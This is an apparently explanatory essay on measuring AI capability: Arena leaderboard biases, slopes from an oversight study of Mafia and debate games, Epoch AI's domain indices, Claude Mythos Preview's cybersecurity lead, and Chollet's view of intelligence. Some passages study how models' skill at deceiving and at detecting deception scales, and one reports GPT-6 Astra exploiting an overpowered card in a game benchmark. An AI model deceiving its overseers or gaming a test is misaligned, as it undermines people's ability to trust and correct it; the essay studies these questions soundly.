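Arena ratings measure which answers people prefer. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that they reward perceived helpfulness and depend only weakly on factual correctness. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers. Voters can also be careless, and *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) examines how arbitrary votes change models' positions on the leaderboard.

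Developers can influence the ratings too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million Arena contests and found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each measured rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated one would, on average, be rated about 20 points too high.

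Training on Arena data may matter more. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. By the Elo formula, this is a gain of about 200 points. The gain might be smaller on the Arena itself, but the whole range of models in the oversight study was only 274 points. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, as the paper discloses.)

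These problems probably make the measured slopes too shallow. The four highest-rated models in the oversight study all came from OpenAI and Google. If private testing or extra data raised their Arena ratings without making them generally more capable, the same difference in game skill would be spread over a wider range of ratings. Random errors in the ratings also flatten a fitted line. The fourteen Arena ratings have a standard deviation of about 80 points, so if random errors with a standard deviation of 40 points contributed to that spread, every slope would be about a quarter too shallow.

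The comparison between roles is more robust. Both lines in a game use the same Arena ratings, so rating errors unrelated to the game flatten both in the same proportion and don't change which is steeper. Errors related to the game could change which is steeper. For instance, if Arena voters favor persuasive answers, the ratings should track skill at playing the Mafia too closely and exaggerate that role's slope. But the villagers' slope was already steeper, so removing this error would only widen the difference.

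Engels and colleagues cite the criticism by Singh and colleagues but still consider Arena ratings a reasonable stand-in for general capability. One could check this by fitting the same game results against a different general measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### What a slope of 1 means

Engels and colleagues describe a slope below 1 as slow improvement in the domain and a slope above 1 as a large return on a small general gain. This reading assumes that a point means the same on both axes, but general ratings come from votes and domain ratings come from games. If Arena voters agreed with each other more, the same models would have general ratings that were further apart, and every slope would be smaller. The slopes would be much larger, also without any change in the models, if general capability were measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which spreads models over far fewer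 points.

The vertical axis has a similar problem. *SocialGym* (2026) had ten models play 18 games and fitted separate Elo ratings for each category. In the negotiation games, the nine models below GPT-5-mini were within 27 points of each other. In normal-form games, where players choose their moves at the same time and a table gives the payoffs, two of Google's Gemma models were 166 points apart. A line through the nine negotiation ratings would be almost flat, whether because general capability helps little in negotiation or because luck decides most of the games.

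Comparing two roles in one game avoids some of these difficulties, but the number of players still matters. In the Mafia game, five villagers vote together against one opponent. If each villager independently identifies the Mafia 60% of the time, a majority is right 68% of the time. If each improves to 70%, the majority improves to 84%. That is a gain of 77 Elo points for a single voter and 151 for the majority. Real villagers hear the same discussion and don't judge independently, so the true effect is probably smaller, but some of the villagers' steeper slope may still come from there being more of them.

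A similar game gave the opposite result. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used a game in which five crewmates try to complete tasks and identify two impostors, who try to kill them undetected. They rated each of 18 models on deception, based on its games as an impostor, and on detection, based on its games as a crewmate. Across 2,054 games, the most advanced models were much better than the others at deception but about as good at detection.

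The design of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's experiment may explain part of the reversal. They assigned models to players at random, so a crewmate usually had four teammates played by other models, while an impostor had only one. An excellent detector therefore had less influence over whether its team won than an excellent deceiver did, which would push the detection ratings closer together. Crewmates could also win by finishing their tasks, without detecting anyone. Together, the two experiments give little support to a general rule about whether detection or deception gains more from capability.

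Ratings like these also include no people, so they place models only relative to each other, as *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out about another set of Mafia ratings. A fitted slope can convert the gap between two models, but a human target can't be placed on the curve until people play the game too.

### Models that are off the curve

A curve gives every model with the same general rating the same domain rating. Real models differ from it, and some differ by a lot. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, studied this in Mini-Mafia, a version of Mafia reduced to one conversation. A detective knows who the Mafia player is and must convince a villager, the Mafia player denies it, and the villager's vote usually decides the game. Ten models played 14,000 games in different combinations of roles. The researchers summarised the results with the formula

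$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m - d),$$

where $p$ is the Mafia player's chance of winning, $m$ is its skill at deception, $d$ is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and $v$ is the villager's skill at telling them apart. If $v$ is zero, the villager votes at random and the other two skills make no difference.

The formula worked well on combinations of models left out of the fit, with a squared error 77% lower than that of always guessing 50%. However, it needs three numbers for every model, and general capability would have predicted them poorly. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was the best villager and voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 voted correctly 50.6% of the time, about the same as chance, and ranked below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

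Claude Sonnet 4's result may partly reflect habit. In a sample game, the model wrote that it was leaning toward believing the detective and then voted to arrest her. Costa and Vicente used a single set of instructions for their main results and warn that different instructions could change the scores. But a measure of domain skill has to include habits, because a villager that usually distrusts the detective is a poor overseer even if it could reason to the right answer.

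Model size is an equally unreliable guide in some of the *SocialGym* games. In the normal-form games, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 came second and the 12-billion-parameter version came last. In the two economic games, Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, came second. The games couldn't reliably separate any of the nine models below GPT-5-mini, so that ranking means little by itself, and it is hard to say how much of the mismatch between size and rank reflects real specialisation. The six games with hidden roles, which resemble Mafia, produced the same ranking as all 18 games together, so some tasks follow general capability much more closely than others.

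A model's training could also move it off the curve. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that most reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering, were better at deception than their detection ratings would suggest. None of the fourteen models in the oversight study were reasoning models. If reasoning training improves deception skill more than detection skill, slopes from these older models would underestimate how well newer ones deceive.

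### How precise the slopes are

Engels and colleagues plot their slopes in a chart without printing the values, but a rough calculation suggests how uncertain they are. If a model's domain rating is typically 50 points above or below the line, the study's fourteen Arena ratings give a 95% margin of error of about ±0.37 on a slope. An estimate of 0.5 would then be compatible with anything from 0.13 to 0.87. The margin on the difference between two roles' slopes would be about ±0.5. The bootstrap intervals describe only how much each model's rating could change if the games were played again. They omit the uncertainty from the choice of models, which could move the line even if every rating were exact.

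The real margins may be wider because Google or Meta made eleven of the fourteen models. Models from one developer tend to share training data and methods, so these eleven provide less information than eleven unrelated models would. The debate game used only thirteen models because Gemini Pro was no longer available.

The data also cover a limited range. The weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so the estimates of oversight across a general gap of 400 points, such as the 51.7% for debate, assume that the lines continue without a plateau. A plateau just above 1377 would not have shown up in these results. The researchers ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, and much more capable models have come out since. No direct replication with newer models seems to have appeared by October 2026, so the evidence about them comes from related games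 with different rules and ratings.

Even an exact slope would be of limited use for comparing two similar systems, because each model's distance above or below the line can easily outweigh a small lead in general capability. Researchers could add a term for that distance, but to estimate it they would have to test the model in the domain, which the line was supposed to make unnecessary.

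## The case for a separate scale for each domain

Supporters of separate scales think the gap between a model's actual skill in a domain and the skill predicted from its general capability is often the most useful part of the data, although anyone making the prediction would treat it as error. In the supporters' view, developers build skills largely one at a time, by choosing fields and collecting training data for each, and a general score is just an average of the results. If so, evaluators need a scale built from mathematics tests to find out how far a system is from its target in mathematics.

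### What remains after general capability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* provides some support for this. It applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the general index. The first component explains about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so it is close to a plain average of the benchmarks, and Epoch AI interprets it as general capability. This share is well below the 66% to 90% found in the larger factor studies, perhaps because Epoch AI's tests cover a broader range, including video, computer use and a factory-building game.

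The second component is much smaller. These seven benchmarks account for more than 80% of its total weight:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
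| VPCT | Predicting a ball's path from a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, which involve many steps using software tools, than at mathematics and vision. The component got its name because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

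Principal component analysis requires the second set of weights to be orthogonal to the first, meaning that the products of the paired weights must sum to zero. Since the first set is all positive, the second must contain both signs, so the negative weight on FrontierMath doesn't show that agentic training harms mathematics. The informative result is that the four agentic benchmarks have weights of the same sign and one developer's models fall at the same end of the component.

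Even this grouping is somewhat uncertain. In a parallel analysis, the second component was only borderline significant. Many models also lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, this makes the family look more uniform than it is. Still, the pattern fits common beliefs about Anthropic's priorities, and *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* cites it as a sign that benchmark scores have more than one dimension.

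### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce a dominant first component. In the *deep* world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the *contingent* world, there are many abilities, and improving one does not improve the others. But customers want models that can do many things, so developers work to improve every ability.

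AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, which seemed to fit the contingent world. Early large language models seemed to fit the deep world better, because they beat specialised systems at many language tasks after being trained only to predict the next word of web text.

A simple formula (not Epoch AI's own) shows why benchmark scores can barely tell these worlds apart. Suppose a model's skill in field $k$ is

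$$d_k = a\,g + (1-a)\,e_k,$$

where $g$ is an ability shared by all fields, $e_k$ is what the developer has achieved through separate work on field $k$, and $a$ is between 0 and 1. The deep world has $a = 1$ and the contingent world has $a = 0$. If a general score is the average of the skills across all fields, the difference between a domain gap and the general gap is

$$\Delta_k - \Delta_{\text{general}} = (1-a)\,\big(\Delta e_k - \overline{\Delta e}\big),$$

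where $\overline{\Delta e}$ is the average gap in separate work. In the deep world this difference is always zero. But it is also zero in the contingent world if the leading developer is ahead by the same amount in every field. The worlds look different only when developers spread their efforts unevenly. For example, if a developer in the contingent world raises one of five fields by 10 points and leaves the others alone, its domain gap in that field changes by 10 points and its general gap by 2.

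Claudiness may result from uneven effort. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and if progress there carried over fully, its models should also have been exceptional at advanced mathematics, but they were not. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for the contingent world. It is more persuaded by developers' heavy spending on specialised data, such as practice environments for particular industries. However, such data might also improve performance in many other fields, so experiments on transfer between domains are a better guide than spending.

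Epoch AI also suggests writing a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it still follow general capability. This is hard to do because people outside the companies don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for the models. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which may bias the set of tests available for this comparison.

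If skills in different domains improve together only because developers fund progress in all of them, a general score can keep predicting domain skill for years, but only while that funding continues. The score would not show whether developers had neglected a field or put unusual effort into one, so evaluators who care about a particular field, such as cybersecurity, would have to test it directly.

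### How a domain-specific index works

Epoch AI's domain-specific indices, which re-estimate only a model's ability from its scores in one field, do this without giving up a common unit.

Suppose every benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A score of $p$ then implies an ability of 150 plus ten times $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

| Tests | Score | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Implied ability |
|---|---|---|---|
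| Mathematics | 73% | 1.0 | 160 |
| Everything else | 62% | 0.5 | 155 |

The five-point difference between the two abilities is large enough to matter. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on the general index corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

Real benchmarks differ in difficulty and slope, and a single ability value rarely fits all their scores. Epoch AI therefore finds the best overall fit with the squared-error method of the original general index instead of the newer Bayesian one.

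However, the general index includes the mathematics benchmarks too, so the general value to compare with the 160 is above 155. If one benchmark in four is a mathematics test, the best single fit to all four scores is about 156, and the model's lean toward mathematics appears as four points instead of five. If half the benchmarks are mathematics tests, the general value is about 157 and the lean shrinks to less than three points. A general index that left out the domain under study would avoid this problem. The existing index already comes close to doing so for cybersecurity, which it barely covers.

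### Claude in software engineering and mathematics

In May 2026, Epoch AI used these indices to find that most generations of Claude were relatively strong in software engineering and relatively weak in mathematics. Recent models still had the advantage in software engineering, but their shortfall in mathematics had nearly disappeared.

This is consistent with the second component but does not independently confirm it, because both analyses use much of the same data. It also shows that the shortfall faded within a few generations. A fixed trait of Anthropic's training method is unlikely to explain that, but a change in priorities could, as could a general improvement that helped most where Claude had been weakest.

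Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected version of the FrontierMath benchmark in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This lead shows high mathematical skill, but not necessarily that the model is better at mathematics than at other subjects. A model with high enough general capability would lead a mathematics benchmark even if mathematics were its weakest subject.

The index measures how hard a task is for AI models on average, so neither the advantage nor the shortfall shows how a model compares with people. A model can have a positive lean in a field where it is far below human professionals, or a negative one in a field where it is far above them.

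### Two benchmarks are enough for a domain score

Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks for a domain value, compared with four for a general one. With so few tests, one unusual result has a large effect. In the worked example, a mathematics score of 78% instead of 73% would raise the model's ability from 160 to nearly 163, which is more than half the lean that the comparison is meant to detect.

Anthropic's tests of how much its models can speed up the training of a small language model show how such errors arise. Anthropic had run the tests on whatever type of processor was available, and in June 2026 it repeated them on a single type. The average speed-up for Opus 4.7 rose from 35 to 51 times, while that for Opus 4.6 rose only from 30 to 31. The later model's advantage therefore grew from about 16% to 65%, although neither model had changed.

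The new results also ranked Opus 4.8 well below its predecessor, Opus 4.7, at 33 times. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further optimisation, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's. A single behaviour like this has little effect on a broad index, but it could determine which model appears more skilled in an index with only two benchmarks.

Epoch AI publishes uncertainty intervals, which partly address this problem. It repeatedly draws a model's benchmarks at random, with repeats allowed, and re-estimates the ability each time. If a model has only two benchmarks, a quarter of the draws use only the first, a quarter use only the second, and half use both, so the interval is wide when the two give different estimates. If the estimates happen to be close, the interval can be narrow even though two benchmarks cover very little of the field.

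### Growth rates and anchor models

The reason domain values can't show which field is advancing faster lies in how the general index fits its benchmarks. Take two invented fields in which typical models with general values of 140 and 150 get these scores:

| Field | Score at 140 | Score at 150 | Fitted slope | Change in domain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 27% | 73% | 0.2 | 10 points |
| Slow | 38% | 62% | 0.1 | 10 points |

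Scores rose by 46 percentage points in the first field and 24 in the second. But the general fit attributes this difference to the benchmarks, by giving the first field's benchmark a steeper slope. When Epoch AI holds the slopes fixed and re-estimates ability in each field, the typical model gains 10 points in both. The method can still detect a model that jumps ahead in one field, because the slopes are estimated from all the models' scores.

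According to Epoch AI's documentation, Epoch AI estimates the domain values and then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Taken literally, this puts the two anchor models 20 points apart in every domain, the same as their gap on the general scale. The rescaling itself would produce this match, so the match would not be evidence that general capability predicts domain skill.

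The choice of anchors makes this more serious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the five models that score highest on the Claudiness component, and GPT-5 is among the five that score lowest. The rescaling would remove the difference in profile between them and pass some of it on to other models. Suppose their software engineering values before the rescaling were 134 and 149:

| Model | General value | Software engineering, before | Software engineering, after |
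|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 134 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 149 | 150 |
| Newer model | 160 | 160 | 165 |

The rescaling stretches the 15 points between the anchors to 20 and continues the stretch above them. This hides the first model's real advantage and makes the newer model appear to have one it doesn't. Some of recent Claude models' apparent strength in software engineering could come from this. However, the rescaling would shift any other model with the same general and domain values by the same amount, so it's safer to compare Claude with other developers' models of similar general capability than to compare its software engineering value with its own general value.

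The anchors in the general index have no uncertainty of their own, as Epoch AI explains, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. In a domain with few benchmarks, an unlucky score for GPT-5 would shift the other models' domain values while both anchors stayed fixed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test case for a separate scale. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it offered access only to selected partners, largely because of the model's cybersecurity skills. Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cybersecurity benchmarks.

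To settle the question, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of public results into a cybersecurity index. Epoch AI first fitted the general and cybersecurity benchmarks together, then re-estimated each model's ability from the cybersecurity results. It compared the models with a straight line through the progress made since early 2025:

| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
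|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

Both models were probably ahead of the trend, but these figures alone don't establish that Mythos Preview was further ahead than GPT-5.5. If the two errors were independent, the four-month difference would have a 90% interval of roughly −1 to 9 months. The true interval may be narrower, because both estimates use the same trend line and many of the same tests. A model released later also has to be more capable to be equally far ahead of the trend, so being four months further ahead isn't the same as being four months more capable.

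The disagreement arose partly because two versions of Mythos Preview were in circulation. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training was complete, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Critics who saw little difference between the two companies' models were often right about the version they had data for.

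Many of the early comparisons also relied on saturated tests, on which the best models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. Such a result sets a lower limit on the model's ability but no upper limit. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 became clearer once evaluators had newer benchmarks with room for higher scores.

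The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be well below 100%. Epoch AI treated 95% as a perfect score on one benchmark because about 5% of its task descriptions were too vague. On another, it set the ceiling at 65% after the benchmark's creators estimated that models could solve only 60 to 70% of the tasks under the test conditions. Any ceiling of 50% or more on the second benchmark gave similar results, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on choosing 65%.

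The index also had to leave out some evidence that favoured Mythos Preview. AISI reported that the April version completed one of its simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed each time. But AISI did not publish the average progress per attempt, which Epoch AI needed.

Even a cybersecurity index can be too broad. Epoch AI distinguishes between finding weaknesses in software and showing that someone could exploit them. Its benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, and no public benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code still left room for higher scores. Serious weaknesses reported by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the rise could reflect more searching rather than greater skill. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools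 had already checked, Mythos Preview found just one minor weakness. Its seven-month lead therefore doesn't apply to both skills.

The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that the cybersecurity skills of today's leading models reflect a longstanding trend rather than a jump. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has a stake in the question. But the two positions are closer than they sound, because a three-month lead, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, might not stand out in a trend that covers many years.

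### How much of the lead was general

A seven-month lead in cybersecurity doesn't imply that Mythos Preview was specialised in cybersecurity. If it was also seven months ahead in general, a general score would have predicted its cybersecurity skill well.

Anthropic tracks general capability with its own version of Epoch AI's general index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so the values aren't comparable with those of the public index. Anthropic divided the recent rate of progress on its index by the earlier rate. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three models before Mythos Preview marked the boundary between the two periods. So Mythos Preview was above trend in general capability too, although Anthropic warns that the error bars are large and that few of its tests are hard enough to measure the model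 well.

These ratios can be converted into months. If progress runs at $r$ times the old rate for $T$ months, a model ends up $(r-1)T$ months ahead of the old trend. Opus 4.6 came out about two months before Mythos Preview. If the ratio of 4.3 uses that release as its dividing point, the general lead was about 6.6 months. The ratio of 1.86 would give a similar lead, six to seven months, if its dividing point was seven or eight months before Mythos Preview. This rough reconstruction suggests that the general lead may have been about as large as the lead in cybersecurity.

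However, the two leads are measured against different trends. Epoch AI's trend covers several developers' models, while Anthropic's covers only Anthropic models. Anthropic also admits that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks might strengthen or weaken its result. If its internal tests favour coding and agentic work, its index will count some of the skills behind cybersecurity as general capability.

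Later models help to interpret the jump. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, released in June, gives its value and a revised one for Mythos Preview. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 followed over the summer:

| Model | General value on Anthropic's index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 |
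| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was above the old trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been, as if the line had shifted upward once and then continued at the same slope. In September, it reported roughly the same pattern for Mythos 5.1. If Mythos Preview had started a period of faster progress, its successors should have moved further and further above the old trend. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had stayed on the old line, so the jump did not immediately extend to all of Anthropic's models.

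Opus 5 and Mythos 5 provide the clearest comparison between general capability and cybersecurity. Their general values are statistically indistinguishable, but Anthropic says that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. It tested both on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that awards up to 16 points per attempt for partial progress:

| Model | Average points (of 16) | Attempts with full completion |
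|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |

Opus 5's average score was 87% of the way from Opus 4.8's to Mythos 5's. This suggests that general improvement can produce most of a large gain in a specialised field, which counts against the purest form of the contingent view. But this is only one benchmark, and Opus 5 may have learned much of what it needed from ordinary programming tasks, which are closely related to cybersecurity.

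The two models had equal general values but different strengths. On a difficult version of the model-training task, Opus 5 achieved an average speed-up of 14 times, compared with 8 times for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did better at building a compiler, passing 85% of the complex tests while Opus 5 passed 81%. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 is 6% behind Mythos 5 in average points but 25% behind in full completions, so a safety threshold based on completed attacks would separate the two models much more clearly than one based on partial progress.

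## The case that skill scores do not measure intelligence

Claude Opus 5 scored close to Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained it on cybersecurity tasks. If another model had needed years of special practice to reach the same score, many people would call Opus 5 the more intelligent of the two, but the scores would not show the difference. Some researchers think this is a flaw in every comparison based on skill, whether it uses one scale or many.

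The best-known version of this argument comes from François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. He later co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests based on his ideas. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that a system's skill depends heavily on what it already knows and how much it has practised. Developers control both, so they can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. That system may still fail at anything its training didn't cover.

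The difference between skill and intelligence is easy to overlook because skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and could presumably have learned many other things the same way. A chess program, however, might have got its skill from its programmers, in which case the intelligence was theirs. Chollet concludes that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to learn a wide range of new skills.

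Averaging scores across many benchmarks doesn't separate domain-specific skill from general capability. If a developer trains a model specifically for forty fields, its average score rises just as it would if the model had become better at learning. The average would still predict performance in those forty fields, but it might be a poor predictor of performance in a field the model wasn't trained for.

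### Intelligence as learning efficiency

Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks that nobody told them about in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. His definition has four parts:

- The *scope* is the set of tasks over which the comparison applies. A system can be intelligent over board games but not over household chores.
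- *Priors* are what the system already knows about a task before it starts to practise.
- *Experience* is what it learns about the task from practice.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the situations in the final test differ from those in practice.

For a single task, and leaving out some averaging and weighting, his formula is roughly

$$\text{efficiency} = \text{skill reached} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

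The three quantities in the fraction are shares of the information needed to perform the task at that level. Suppose two systems both reach 90% on a sorting task (the values are made up):

| | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| System B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

B practised on nearly every situation in the test, so it had little left to work out, while A saw far fewer and had to generalise. They are equally skilled in this domain, but A learned 18 times as efficiently and should need much less practice on the next task.

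Nobody can calculate the values in Chollet's formula for intelligence for a real model. The formula measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces the required output, and no general procedure can find that program. Developers also disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can't estimate a model's experience. In practice, researchers try to keep priors and experience low and similar for all test-takers, then compare the resulting skill.

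*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that defining intelligence as learning efficiency fully captures the everyday idea, but accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence. Even this weaker claim implies that skill scores are an incomplete measure of intelligence.

### Intelligence, achievement and construct validity

Ilić and Gignac, who found the strongest evidence for a general factor in language models, called it "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise built up through training. A factor describes how models differ from each other, and a model's position on it would be the same whether it came from intelligence or achievement.

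Ilić and Gignac discuss a test that the psychologist Detterman proposed in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests. At the first level, programmers could supply data and algorithms after seeing what the tests required, much as IBM had prepared Watson for the quiz. At the second level, the system would have to rely on the data and algorithms it already had, and only success at this level would count as intelligence. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models have partly met the second level's conditions, since developers are not supposed to train on benchmark questions. But they left the question open because the models often failed to generalise what they had learned.

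Before asking whether an ability amounts to intelligence, one might ask whether a benchmark measures the ability at all. Psychologists call this *construct validity*. A model can do well on a mathematics benchmark because its training data contained the questions, or badly because the answer key has mistakes. Kearns tries to separate such effects from ability with a model that, in outline, has two steps:

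$$\text{ability}_k = f_k(\text{size}) + u_k, \qquad \text{score}_j = \sum_k \lambda_{jk}\,\text{ability}_k + \varepsilon_j.$$

Here $u_k$ is the part of ability $k$ that a model's size doesn't explain, $\lambda_{jk}$ is how much test $j$ draws on that ability, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the error specific to that test.

Kearns's version includes both the size term, which ordinary factor models lack, and the error term, which observational scaling laws lack. It predicted unseen benchmarks better than the scaling laws did, and it fitted the data better than factor models on measures that penalise complexity.

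This makes a capability estimate more trustworthy, but it doesn't address Chollet's objection. Two models of the same size can have had very different amounts of practice in mathematics, and Kearns's equations would measure the ability each ended up with, regardless of practice.

### Separating reasoning from knowledge

Most benchmark questions require several abilities at once. A model may fail a chemistry question because of bad reasoning or because it lacks a fact, such as the boiling point of a compound. ADeLe (short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels") is designed to separate these causes by rating the questions. The ADeLe Team defined 18 kinds of demand, including attention, several types of reasoning, and knowledge of various sciences, and wrote a rubric for rating how much of each a question requires.

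Researchers can use the ratings to plot a model's success rate against the level of each demand. The model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, and the 18 abilities form its profile. For example, a model might usually solve questions that need difficult reasoning but only school-level chemistry, and fail those that need simple reasoning but graduate chemistry. This model lacks knowledge of chemistry, but its average score across both types of question would not show this.

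Such profiles predict which questions a model will answer correctly. AUROC measures how well they do this. It is the chance that a question the model gets right has a higher predicted probability of success than one it gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On tasks left out of the fitting, AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 across all 15 models. For GPT-4o, it was 0.88 on new questions from tasks used in the fitting and 0.85 on tasks left out. This small drop suggests that the profiles capture something more general than skill at particular benchmarks.

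The team also compared what 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with what their questions required. For each benchmark, it counted the abilities that were either claimed or measured and calculated the share that were both. The highest share was 40%, and nine of the 14 scored zero. A "reasoning" score from such a test could mostly reflect knowledge or reading, so a gap between two models' scores might not be a gap in reasoning.

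ADeLe also avoids a weakness of factor analysis. If every model in a sample has an ability, or every model lacks it, the ability produces no differences between them and won't appear as a factor. A rubric written in advance still includes it. The team concludes that language models do reason, up to a level that varies by model. However, its published results cover only models from before March 2025, such as OpenAI's o1, and the team says the method needs updating for more powerful systems. ADeLe measures reasoning at only one moment, and a model could have reached its measured level through training, as with any other skill.

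### Learning a board game by playing it

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test of learning from experience that comes closer to Chollet's definition because it measures improvement. Models play an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, in which a player can complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI chose the game because models were unlikely to have seen much of it in training. Each run has ten playthroughs. The first eight are for practice, and the model can keep notes on what it learns. The score is the better of the last two.

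To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch AI also runs each model with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as it can immediately. The learning score is then

$$L = \text{best of the last two after eight practice games} - \text{best of two without practice}.$$

A model that completes 12 objectives with or without practice has the same final score as one that improves from 7 to 12 with practice, but their learning scores are 0 and 5.

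At first, models barely learned. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported flat results over as many as 30 playthroughs for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did better than models from a year earlier only because they started at a higher level. Their main weakness was managing "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. Both lost 2.1 cards per round this way, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for a random player.

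By October 2026 this had changed. In one setting, Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after practice than without it, and other leading models gained two or three. These gains are moderate and sensitive to how the test handles memory. When a model's record of the game gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary. Earlier in the year, summarising more often raised GPT-5.5's final score by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. That is about as much as most newer models gain from practice. An outside audit concluded that the test may measure continual learning but probably doesn't bring out everything models can do.

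GPT-6 Astra's result raised a different problem. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a summary of work by one of the test's developers, says that Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI then banned the card, since it wanted to measure broad learning and not the discovery of a single trick. But the best human player had used the same card, and finding an overlooked strategy in an unfamiliar game is arguably a good example of intelligence. Even with the card banned, Astra averaged above the median human player. (Thirteen people with varying experience had completed the test under similar conditions.)

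### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to make it hard to score well through extensive training or built-in knowledge alone. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on basic concepts such as objects and counting, so specialised knowledge should not help people or models much. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden tasks of the first version. Each task in the second version was solved by at least two members of the public without training.

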